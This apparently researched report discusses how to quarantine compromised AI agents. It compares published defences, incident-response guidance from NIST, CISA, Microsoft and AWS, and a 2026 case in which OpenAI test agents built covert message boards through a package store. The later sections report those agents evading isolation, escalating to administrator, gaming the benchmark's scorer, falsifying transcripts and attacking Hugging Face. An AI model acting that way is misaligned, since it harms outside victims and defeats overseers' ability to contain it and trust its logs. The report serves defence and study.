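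*PropGuard* looks for where the bad influence entered the team, cleans the message, memory or tool output responsible, and reruns every later step that depended on it. In randomly connected teams running GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the share of compromised agents from 48.3% to 7.3% under tool attacks and from 45.7% to 7.7% under memory attacks. *GUARDIAN*, by Zhou, Wang and Yang, proposed removing anomalous agents from later rounds, which left 22.3% of agents compromised under the same tool attacks.

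INFA-Guard left 17.7% compromised in that comparison, far more than the 2.1% in its own paper. *PropGuard* followed that paper's set-up and used the same model, so the results seem to depend a good deal on details of the attacks or the implementation. An operator shouldn't expect the published figures to hold in a real fleet.

Rerunning can correct a summary, but it can't recover a refund that an agent has already paid. Question-and-answer tests don't show this limit.

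The most direct repair changes a model's internal activations. AcMAS, the system in *When Agents Go Rogue*, averages the activations of healthy agents and measures each agent's distance from that average. It leaves an agent alone if the distance is 0.12 or less. Above that, it moves the agent's activations towards the average and has the agent write its response again. The correction grows with the distance, so the activations move about a third of the way at 0.2 and all the way at 0.35 or more.

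In one test, five specialised agents answered multi-step questions. An attacker who poisoned some of their memories cut the share of exactly correct answers from 62.1% to 4.4%, and AcMAS restored it to 61.9%. This recovery is surprisingly good, because a fully corrected agent gets the average state of healthy agents, which should contain little about its own job.

Three of the papers compare repair directly with removal:

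| Test | Success with removal | Success with repair | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PropGuard*, misleading prompts | 76.7% | 83.3% | Most agents answer correctly |
| *PropGuard*, tool attacks | 86.7% | 96.7% | Most agents resist the attack |
| *PropGuard*, memory attacks | 85.0% | 93.3% | Most agents answer correctly |
| *When Agents Go Rogue*, memory attacks | 68% | 98% | The team produces a final answer |
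| Li and colleagues, coding | 66.5% | 84.9% | The code passes its tests |

The first four rows are the fairest comparisons because both columns use the same detector. In *PropGuard*, removal means cutting off the harmful influence without repairing its source. The gap is largest for the five specialists. Isolating one of them often left the others without information they needed. In the coding comparison, the version with removal also acted on much weaker evidence, so the result doesn't show the effect of removal alone.

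### Repairs to healthy agents

Because detectors make mistakes, Li and colleagues tested whether a single failed check is enough evidence to isolate an agent. They ran teams of coding agents on four frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with one attack prompt for every five ordinary tasks. Some agents were sleepers, which behave well until a trigger appears. Isolating an agent after one failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. DynaTrust, which waits for evidence to build up, blocked 92.4% and wrongly flagged only 2.2%, so waiting seems worth the small loss in protection.

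DynaTrust gives each agent a trust score and replaces the agent when the score falls below 0.3. In simplified form, the score is

good actions / (good actions + penalty × bad actions)

A long good record can protect an agent that turns bad. With a penalty of 10, the score of an agent with 20 good actions falls below 0.3 after five bad ones, but an agent with 100 good actions stays above that level until the 24th. In a trial of 100 turns with 20 attacks, DynaTrust didn't replace the sleeper agent until turn 69, although it could still block individual instructions before then. An operator could limit this by counting only recent actions.

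A mistaken repair often does less harm than a mistaken isolation. In one example from *PropGuard*, three of eight agents had poisoned memories. The system found all three but also flagged a healthy agent. It had that agent write its reply again, and the team still reached the right answer.

AcMAS wrongly flagged 4–7% of healthy agents on familiar tasks. When the researchers moved it from common-sense questions to jobs that used tools, it flagged every healthy agent. Adding 200 examples of healthy work on the new jobs to the original 100 reduced this to 16%, and adding 300 reduced it to 7%. An operator who gives a fleet a new kind of job should therefore recalculate the healthy average before allowing automatic corrections. Otherwise, the system might push every agent towards the wrong kind of work. Like other methods that read activations, AcMAS won't work on most rented models.

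These experiments test a narrow range of conditions. The main results for INFA-Guard and PropGuard come from three rounds of discussion, whereas real agents may work for days and leave files behind. AcMAS detected compromised agents in teams of up to 80, but those tests didn't measure repair. The attacks also came from known families, and INFA-Guard and PropGuard were trained on simulated examples of them. A new kind of attack could be much more effective, especially if the attacker knows how the defence works. For instance, *When Agents Go Rogue* leaves open whether an attacker could slowly shift the healthy average.

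### Letting an agent back in

Before releasing an agent after a confirmed compromise, the operator should know what caused the compromise and have cleared every place where it could remain. The agent also needs new credentials, and the agents and stores it reads from should be clean or disconnected. A quarantine that ends automatically after a set time does not ensure any of these conditions.

The operator should then test the agent on jobs where the compromise would show. If resets work 90% of the time, the agent starts with a 10% chance of still being compromised. If a surviving compromise would cause an alarm in 20% of test jobs, ten jobs without an alarm lower that chance to about 1%. But if it would cause an alarm in only 1% of jobs, ten jobs without one lower the chance only to about 9%. An agent that had learned to skip approval for refunds should therefore be tested on refunds, because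 even many research summaries without an alarm would be weak evidence that the reset worked.

For the same reason, a high trust score soon after a restart is weak evidence. In Li and colleagues' trial, the replacement agent reached a score of about 0.95 within three harmless turns.

Releasing the agent in stages limits the damage if the tests missed something. For a coordinator like B, with the same assumptions as before, the stages could be:

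| Stage | What B may do | Harm if B is still compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on copies of jobs, with no real recipients or tools | 0 |
| 2 | Instruct two workers, with read-only tools | 6 |
| 3 | Instruct ten workers and take actions that staff can undo | About 30 |
| 4 | Do its normal job | 70 |

Fully releasing B right after the reset would carry a 10% chance of losing 70 units, an expected loss of 7. If B first passes ten informative tests in stage 1, the expected loss in stage 2 is less than 0.1. The operator should move B to the next stage after a set number of relevant jobs, and wait until last to restore its right to change shared memory or start helpers. If workers can't wait that long, a standby can instruct the rest of them in the meantime.

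The operator should take a new alarm about a recently reset agent more seriously than a first alarm. If C has a 10% chance of still being compromised after its reset, a flag from its usual detector raises that chance to 64%. The same flag would raise it to only 25% for an agent with no such history. If the same compromise returns after a thorough reset, the operator should look for a source outside the agent, such as a poisoned package, a compromised neighbour or the model's weights, before resetting it again.

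## How responders isolate compromised computers, and what differs for agents

Security teams have isolated compromised computers for decades, and the US government has published instructions for doing it. NIST, the national standards institute, issued its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* in 2012. In 2021, CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, adapted that guide for civilian federal agencies in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks*.

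*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a rewrite of NIST's 2012 guide. According to the new version, incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and staff usually dealt with one in a day or two, but incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. It leaves out most of the detailed instructions because techniques change too fast for a fixed document. It treats incident response as a permanent part of managing risk instead of an occasional job for a separate team, and advises teams to share lessons while an incident is still under way. The 2012 guide is still the better source on choosing a form of containment.

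### From alert to recovery

Suppose a detector flags a payroll clerk's laptop because it logged in to several servers overnight. The security team first looks for an innocent explanation. CISA gives the example of an administrator using remote tools to update software.

If the alarm seems real, the team decides how urgent it is. NIST advises prioritising incidents by how much they disrupt the organisation's work, what information is at risk, and how hard recovery would be, rather than handling them in the order they arrive.

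The team then works out how far the intruder has got, a step known as scoping. It looks for how the intruder got in, which accounts they control, and anything that would let them return. It searches other machines for each clue it finds, such as an internet address that the laptop contacted. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.

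Containment comes next. NIST lists six criteria for choosing a method, and all six apply to coordinator B from the earlier example:

| Criterion | Coordinator B |
|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | 70 units of harm by the next review if B is compromised |
| Need to preserve evidence | B's context and messages show what it told each worker |
| Availability of services | Isolation leaves 20 workers without instructions |
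| Time and resources needed | A standby needs an up-to-date task list |
| Effectiveness | Isolation stops all further harm by B, while a rate limit stops 80% of the spread |
| Duration | A rate limit can last until the next review, but isolation should end sooner |

The list does not include the probability that the machine is compromised. CISA's incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity that is, or might turn out to be, a major incident. An operator who thinks there is a 10% chance that B is compromised is at an earlier stage and also has to weigh that probability.

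Before anyone changes the laptop, the team copies its disk and its working memory. Some malicious programs exist only in memory, so switching the machine off would destroy the evidence of them. NIST recommends making these copies as soon as anyone suspects an incident, because responders can easily alter a machine by accident while they investigate.

The team can then remove the malicious programs, disable the stolen accounts and fix the weakness that let the intruder in. CISA tells teams to start this work only after they have found every way the intruder could return, contained the activity and collected the evidence. If new signs of compromise appear during containment, the team goes back to scoping.

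To recover, responders restore the laptop from a clean backup or rebuild it, change passwords, and watch it more closely than before, since attackers often return to a target they have already broken into. Nelson and colleagues write that the organisation may even have to replace the hardware if the intruder is very skilled and their methods are only partly known.

### Isolating a machine without losing contact

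Many companies run a security program, such as Microsoft Defender, on every computer. The program reports to a central service and carries out its commands. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, isolating a computer cuts it off from the network but keeps its connection to the Defender service, so staff can still monitor the computer and release it remotely. They can also leave Outlook and Teams working to communicate with the person using it.

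This management channel sometimes fails. A computer that sends all its traffic through a VPN can't reach the Defender service once it is isolated, and one behind a web proxy may be unable to recover. For machines that stop responding, Microsoft provides a script to release them from isolation, which works on only one computer and expires after three days. Without a fallback like this, staff may have to visit each machine, as they did after the faulty McAfee update of 2010.

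Isolation can also disconnect more machines than staff intend, or end by accident. Isolating a Hyper-V server, which runs several virtual computers, disconnects all of them. On Linux, an administrator who adds a firewall rule to an isolated machine accidentally releases it. Operators of agents should therefore enforce isolation outside the suspect agent, where neither the agent nor a routine change to its settings can undo it.

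If a suspect computer doesn't run Defender, Defender can instruct the computers that do to refuse all traffic from it. The instruction can take up to five minutes to reach them, and Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices this way at once. An operator could similarly isolate another company's agent, which it can't shut down, by making its own agents reject that agent's messages.

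### Isolation without human approval

Defender can also isolate computers and disable accounts without human approval. Microsoft calls this automatic attack disruption. To decide which ones to restrict, Defender combines alarms from computers, accounts, email and other sources into a single incident and identifies the computers and accounts the attacker controls.

Microsoft requires detectors to have a precision of at least 99%, measured on real customer data. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, so it corresponds to the probability of compromise after a flag. New detectors first run in audit mode, a trial before general release, and Microsoft then deploys the successful ones in stages.

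A precision of 99% is very hard to reach when compromise is rare. The detector in the earlier fleet of 5,000 agents flags 294 healthy agents and has a precision of 25%. To reach 99%, it could flag no more than one healthy agent.

The same bar would be too strict for an operator who knows how much harm each action would do. None of the three example agents comes close to 99%, so the operator would leave them all alone and give up an expected gain of 16 units. Microsoft has good reason to be stricter, because it acts on other companies' networks and can't know what each isolation will disrupt. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

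In August 2026, Microsoft described an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a malicious file used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Two detectors raised an alarm in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to reach a decision, 14 to start the isolation and 12 to complete it, so most of the 128-second delay came from deciding. Defender detected no further malicious activity. This is one success that a vendor chose to publicise, so it is weak evidence of typical performance.

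That speed might be enough for agents. If a compromised agent contacts one new recipient a minute and has a 0.3 chance of compromising each, it would compromise an average of 0.64 others in 128 seconds, and the outbreak would tend to die out. But the 128 seconds are counted from the first alarm. If the detector took ten minutes to raise that alarm, the agent would compromise about 3.6 others on average.

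Automatic isolation currently covers only workstations. Defender only partly restricts servers that the whole company depends on, because isolating one could do more harm than the attack. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) gives the examples of domain controllers, which check people's logins, and the servers that computers use to find and join the network. Defender blocks the functions that the attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running. This partial restriction is the closest match to coordinator B, whose routine assignments could continue while the operator holds back its free text.

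Companies can exempt particular accounts, device groups and network addresses from automatic action, or require approval for some kinds of repair. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. An intruder who discovered which accounts were exempt would presumably try to use them. But exemptions also guard against provoked quarantines like those Enriquez describes in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026). For an agent as important as B, a partial restriction seems better than an exemption or full automatic isolation.

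Staff can undo every automatic action Microsoft Defender takes. Once they have investigated and dealt with the risk, they can release a device or re-enable an account from the screen that lists those actions, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Automatic device isolation also ends on its own after a set time, which limits the harm from a false alarm that nobody reviews.

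### Isolating at once or watching first

Responders disagree about whether to isolate a compromised machine immediately. CISA warns that some intruders watch for signs of a response and change their methods when they see one. A team that isolates a payroll laptop may alert an intruder who also controls three servers. To avoid alerting intruders, CISA advises responders to phone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and not to upload malicious files to public analysis services.

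NIST considers deliberately delaying containment dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or compromise other systems. An organisation that knowingly allows this may also be liable if the intruder uses its machines to attack someone else. NIST accepts watching an intruder only by diverting them into a sandbox, a closed environment where their activity can do no harm. The organisation needs legal advice before doing this, and CISA reserves the technique for advanced security teams. Nelson and colleagues leave the choice to the organisation, which has to balance quick recovery against a fuller investigation.

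One attack from 2023 supports both sides. According to Microsoft, the attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt a company's devices about half an hour after the activity began. Defender had already contained the account, so the devices Defender protected were safe. Early containment prevented serious damage but didn't remove the attackers, who tried again later that day with other accounts they had compromised.

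Suppose the team has found one foothold, and the intruder has either no others or three more. The intruder does one unit of harm an hour through each foothold. If the team watches for 12 hours, it will find any others and can cut them all off together. If it isolates the first one immediately, the intruder will notice, and the team will need 24 hours to find any others.

| | No other footholds | Three other footholds |
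|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 0 | 72 |
| Watch for 12 hours | 12 | 48 |

Watching is better than isolating at once only if the chance that the intruder has other footholds is more than one in three. If an alerted intruder were no harder to find, the 72 would fall to 36 and isolating at once would always be better. Doubling the hourly harm would double every figure in the table, so it wouldn't change the choice.

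Waiting is too risky when a compromise spreads quickly. One that doubles every ten minutes would reach half of a fleet of 5,000 agents in about two hours, long before the 12 hours were over. Waiting is also too risky when the attacker could do the damage in a single destructive act, such as encrypting every file. Watching first makes most sense against a patient spy who has several footholds and does steady, limited harm, provided the team can remove all the footholds together.

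Isolating at once seems better in most agent compromises, because a false instruction in research agent C's context can't react when the operator isolates B. The exceptions are cases where an attacker directs several agents from outside, or where the agents themselves plan and might notice that a partner has stopped answering.

An operator can also isolate C while watching a copy of its session that has no real tools or recipients. This is easier than building a convincing sandbox for a human intruder, because much of what controls the agent is text that the operator can copy. The copy may still behave differently from C, for example if it is waiting for an answer from the attacker's server.

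Isolation can trigger damage. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and, if it gets no reply, encrypts or overwrites the hard drive. A compromised agent could similarly have told a helper to delete a shared folder if the agent stopped responding. The operator should therefore cut off access for the agent and its helpers at the same moment, at the services they use, so that none of them still has permission to delete anything.

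### Current guidance for agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May, advises organisations to plan for agents to behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by the company TinyFish). This general advice supports using restrictions that are easy to undo, but an operator still needs a procedure for a particular suspect agent.

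OWASP's list of the ten main security risks for agents includes rogue agents, which act harmfully while appearing legitimate. The security company Aikido summarises the recommended protections as strict governance, sandboxing, behaviour monitoring and kill switches.

Amazon's cloud business gives much more specific instructions in AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. The operator first records what is normal for each agent. For a customer service agent this might be how many emails it sends and how often it retrieves different customers' records, while for a coding agent it might be the commands it runs. A drop in the quality of an agent's work can serve as an early warning. When an agent departs far enough from its normal behaviour, software automatically takes three steps:

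1. It saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It denies all permissions to the agent's role, the identity under which the agent uses AWS services, but keeps the role for investigators.
3. It announces the quarantine, so that workflows that depend on the agent switch to a safe fallback.

The trigger measures how unusual the behaviour is, not how likely the agent is to be compromised, so the operator still has to calibrate it and set a separate threshold for each agent.

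Saving the evidence first follows NIST's advice, but an agent that keeps working during the save can continue to mislead other agents. In the earlier example, a two-minute save would raise the average number of agents compromised after the alarm from 0.64 to 1.24, enough for the outbreak to grow. Pausing the agent first would avoid this and still leave its context available to copy.

Responders deny the agent's permissions as well as stopping its program because, AWS warns, someone could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. But denying permissions stops every agent that shares the role, and it doesn't cancel any keys the agent holds for services outside AWS. Giving each agent its own role and keeping a list of its other keys would solve both problems.

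Announcing a quarantine creates a risk, because an attacker who forged the notice could shut down healthy agents without having to fool a detector. OWASP reports that forged messages between agents have misdirected entire clusters of them. Workflows should therefore accept quarantine notices only from the system that carries out quarantines.

AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve restoring an agent. This makes sense after a confirmed compromise, when releasing the agent too early could restart the outbreak. After a false alarm, it can delay the return of a healthy agent, and each extra review period that a healthy B spends in isolation loses another 37 units of work. An operator could let one person release an agent after a clean inspection and require two if the inspection found a compromise.

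AWS also recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter, including whether the fallbacks work.

### Computers and agents compared

| | Computer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A machine that staff can locate, plus the accounts used on it | A session and its credentials, which another session may also use |
| Copies | A new machine takes time to set up | An agent may start helpers within seconds |
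| Speed | Minutes for a worm, often hours or days for a human intruder | Seconds or minutes per message, without breaks |
| Cost of a rebuild | Often a technician's time and a day's work for the user | Little for a new session, but the lost context can stall other agents |
| Where infection persists | Disk, startup programs, scheduled tasks, stolen accounts | Context, memory, shared files, tools, helpers and sometimes model weights |
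| Quality of evidence | Disk and memory images, which a skilled intruder may have altered | Readable logs, but the agent's own account may be false and a rerun may go differently |
| Shared causes of failure | The same operating system, software or security update | The same model, prompt, memory or detector |

Much of the usual order of work also applies to agents. Operators should rank cases by likely harm, save the evidence before changing anything, and find every place a compromise could return from before cleaning up. Working out how far a compromise spread may be easier with agents, because operators can search message logs to find which agents read a particular false instruction. On ordinary computers, investigators often have to reconstruct an intruder's path from scattered technical traces.

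Waiting for a person to confirm the incident works less well with agents. NIST suggests that a caller who gets no response might wait 15 minutes before contacting a manager. An outbreak that doubles every ten minutes would almost triple in that time. The first restriction on an agent should usually be automatic and mild, with people deciding later whether to strengthen or lift it.

Isolating a machine is also a poor guide to isolating an agent. A laptop with no network connection can harm only what is on it. An agent may run on a rented model, act through a dozen online services and store its notes in a shared memory. Blocking one of those connections leaves the others open. Microsoft similarly says of computers that isolating only the device or only the user's account leaves gaps.

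The management channel also needs a different design for agents. Defender's connection goes to a security program that is separate from the software it monitors. If an operator controls an agent by sending it messages, the commands go to the same model that may be following an attacker's instructions. The operator should instead pause, inspect and release agents through the program that runs them. Asking the agent questions can still produce useful evidence, but the operator can't rely on the agent to quarantine itself.

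It is also harder to check whether an agent's unusual activity was authorised. A security team can ask an administrator about a strange login, but an agent's user has usually approved a goal and may know nothing about the steps, as with the assistant that changed a gym's booking system. The operator therefore has to compare each step with the permissions the user gave.

The hardest rule to apply to agents is to fix the weakness before putting a system back to work. A software patch can close a particular hole on every computer that installs it, but no comparable patch exists for prompt injection. A warning or better training only makes an agent less likely to follow the next false instruction. A restored agent may therefore be nearly as easy to mislead as before, so the operator should also block the source of the instruction and withdraw any permission the agent doesn't need.

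## The OpenAI incident of 2026 as a series of quarantine decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must build a working attack from a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and the internet, but they could all download software from the same package store, and they used it to post messages to one another.

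Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had used the main board, and that about 700 of these 1,200 joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. No outside attacker had compromised the agents.

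Almost everything known about the response comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave it out of their investigation.

### 27 June: the run continues

On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the store asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

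On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The port sweep alone was weak evidence, since an agent in a hacking test may well scan a network as part of its job. The board and the route through the store were much stronger evidence, because neither was part of the test. The responders apparently didn't know that agents had made themselves administrators of the store the day before.

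Even without knowing that, they should probably have paused the run. No customers were waiting for the benchmark, so a false quarantine would only have wasted some computing time and delayed the results. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and a compromised run does 50, pausing is worthwhile once the probability of compromise passes 2%. During the pause, responders could have checked the store's list of administrators, where agents had just added two accounts. The run went on, and two days later agents were running their own code on the store.

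### 5 July: a clean store for the same agents

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store, and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement came online early on 6 July without the old messages. OpenAI had also blocked the weakness the agents had used and removed the shared credential from new jobs. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

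This reset of the store was careful, but it treated the incident as a break-in through faulty software. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response, who decided when to restart, were not aware of it or of why communication between agents mattered.

On 8 July, agents built a new message board by creating folders whose names were messages. This took only the permissions an agent needs to install software, so revoking the old credentials couldn't prevent it. Earlier that day, agents had reached the internet through the replacement store, less than two days after the store came online.

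The habit may also have survived in the model's weights. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of its training to 11 June, when the old board was still in use and the model could read earlier agents' posts. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

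Nobody has tested how much this training contributed, and the agents had another reason to look for help. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A small trial could have exposed the problem before OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 2% of agents would misuse the store, a trial of 100 agents has an 87% chance of including at least one that would. The trial would have needed to use the unsolved tasks, since agents that can do their task have little reason to look for a way around it. It might still have underestimated the problem, because many agents joined the board only after finding others there.

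### 8 to 19 July: nobody intervenes

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

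Hugging Face had to contain the attack from its own side. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know on 16 July which model was behind the attack. It could contain the attack without knowing this because it controlled the credentials and machines the agents were using.

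But this left the agents free to act inside OpenAI. On 13 July, they stole the key that the package store used to sign administrator passes. Copies of the key material stayed in a part of the store that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found the copies and made themselves administrators. Isolating every agent that had attacked Hugging Face would not have prevented this unless responders had also cleaned the store and replaced the key.

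A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a cloud service and took full control of one of the machines running the store.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alarms and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets, if the alarm had counted as severe and reached someone immediately. This is a very low threshold for quarantine. It makes sense for evaluations, which can be paused with little disruption, but frequent false alarms would still make the rule hard to follow.

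### From one evaluation to a model family

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. During the day they blocked ExploitGym completely and at first denied all outgoing network access to jobs in the research sandboxes. Later they removed the package store from those sandboxes.

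By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of the models derived from it. The quarantine had grown considerably in four weeks:

| Date | What OpenAI restricted | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing | The board, and agents with administrator rights |
| 5–7 July | The store and its credentials | The models, the evaluation and a way to write messages in the new store |
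| 19–20 July | The evaluation, the store and outgoing network access | The same models in other work |
| 23–25 July | The model family and its derivatives | One little-used checkpoint, until 29 July |

The checkpoint was a saved version of a model from the same family. Such versions make a family harder to quarantine, because the operator needs a complete list of them, the models derived from them and the places where they all run.

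A quarantine this wide also stops a lot of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. The evidence on 27 June would not have justified shutting down a model family. The new board on 8 July was a much better reason to suspect the model itself, because the same behaviour had returned within days of a thorough reset of the store. If responders had seen the board, they could have stopped the evaluation 11 days earlier and checked the model before using it elsewhere.

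### Isolating only the attackers

OpenAI probably couldn't have isolated just the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose to over 90% within hours. Any list of attackers made that morning would have been badly out of date by the afternoon.

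The attackers were also hard to identify. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. Even if all 285 came from attackers, the search found at most 41% of the 700 attackers. The figure of 700 comes from a language model that classified the full set of transcripts weeks after the attack.

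The agents that had used the board were much easier to find. A plain text search for the board's location and the prefix that agents put on their messages found 1,196 transcripts. Together with the earlier set, these covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Responders who knew about the board could have isolated the agents using it without working out what each one was doing.

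The board's users would have been the better group to isolate. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Across the whole period, 700 of the 1,200 board users did, or 58%. At that probability, isolating a board user is worthwhile if quarantining an attacker prevents at least 0.7 times as much harm as a false quarantine causes. The other 500 were not fully healthy either, since they were already using a channel that OpenAI had not authorised.

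Some agents refused, including one that Wijk and colleagues say recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Others objected only to particular steps. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked system because it considered this social engineering. This agent appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. An ethical objection in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave running. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

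Falsified transcripts would have made quarantine decisions somewhat harder, but less so than the speed and scale of the attack. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had altered to show a false result or a command that had not run. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the transcripts still showed how the agents had set them up. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning.

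The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the two groups meant different logs or different attempts. Either way, responders should check transcripts against records that agents can't reach, such as network logs kept on another system.

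Isolating a few coordinators might have slowed the attack. One coordinator, PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Something close to a test of this happened by accident around 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning.

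Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code and regained control of OpenAI's package store the next day. By then a new coordinator had emerged. So many other agents stopped at the same time that we can't tell from this episode what removing the coordinators alone would have done.

### What responders could have known

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response," but attributes this to "the benefit of hindsight." That is partly fair. Nobody at OpenAI could have been expected to know on 5 July that the replacement store had another undiscovered weakness, or that agents would use it to attack Hugging Face.

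The responders could have acted more cautiously without predicting any of this. By 5 July, staff had twice seen agents using a board, in late May and on 27 June, and had found that agents had taken over the store. Each time, agents had got around a restriction. Anyone with all three reports would have had good reason to keep the evaluation paused until someone had explained the agents' behaviour as well as the software fault. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to pause work.

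OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. For the next decision, it matters more how well the monitor would catch a different kind of incident and how often it would interrupt healthy runs.

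### Withdrawing internet access from every evaluation

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A company that finds several models doing this could cut off live internet access in all its evaluations, instead of taking everything away from one family of models as OpenAI did.

OpenAI could cut off internet access without knowing which agents or models were at fault, and evaluations that don't need the live internet could continue. The company has since barred its high-risk research jobs from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, except for a cached-access service that some of them need. This restriction makes most sense when the main danger is harm to outsiders. It doesn't change a model's tendency to work around restrictions, which could still cause harm inside the company.

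How well restricting internet access works also depends on how well the company enforces it. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got online through the package store. Before relying on such a restriction, an operator should test whether any service the agents can still reach will fetch pages or send data for them.
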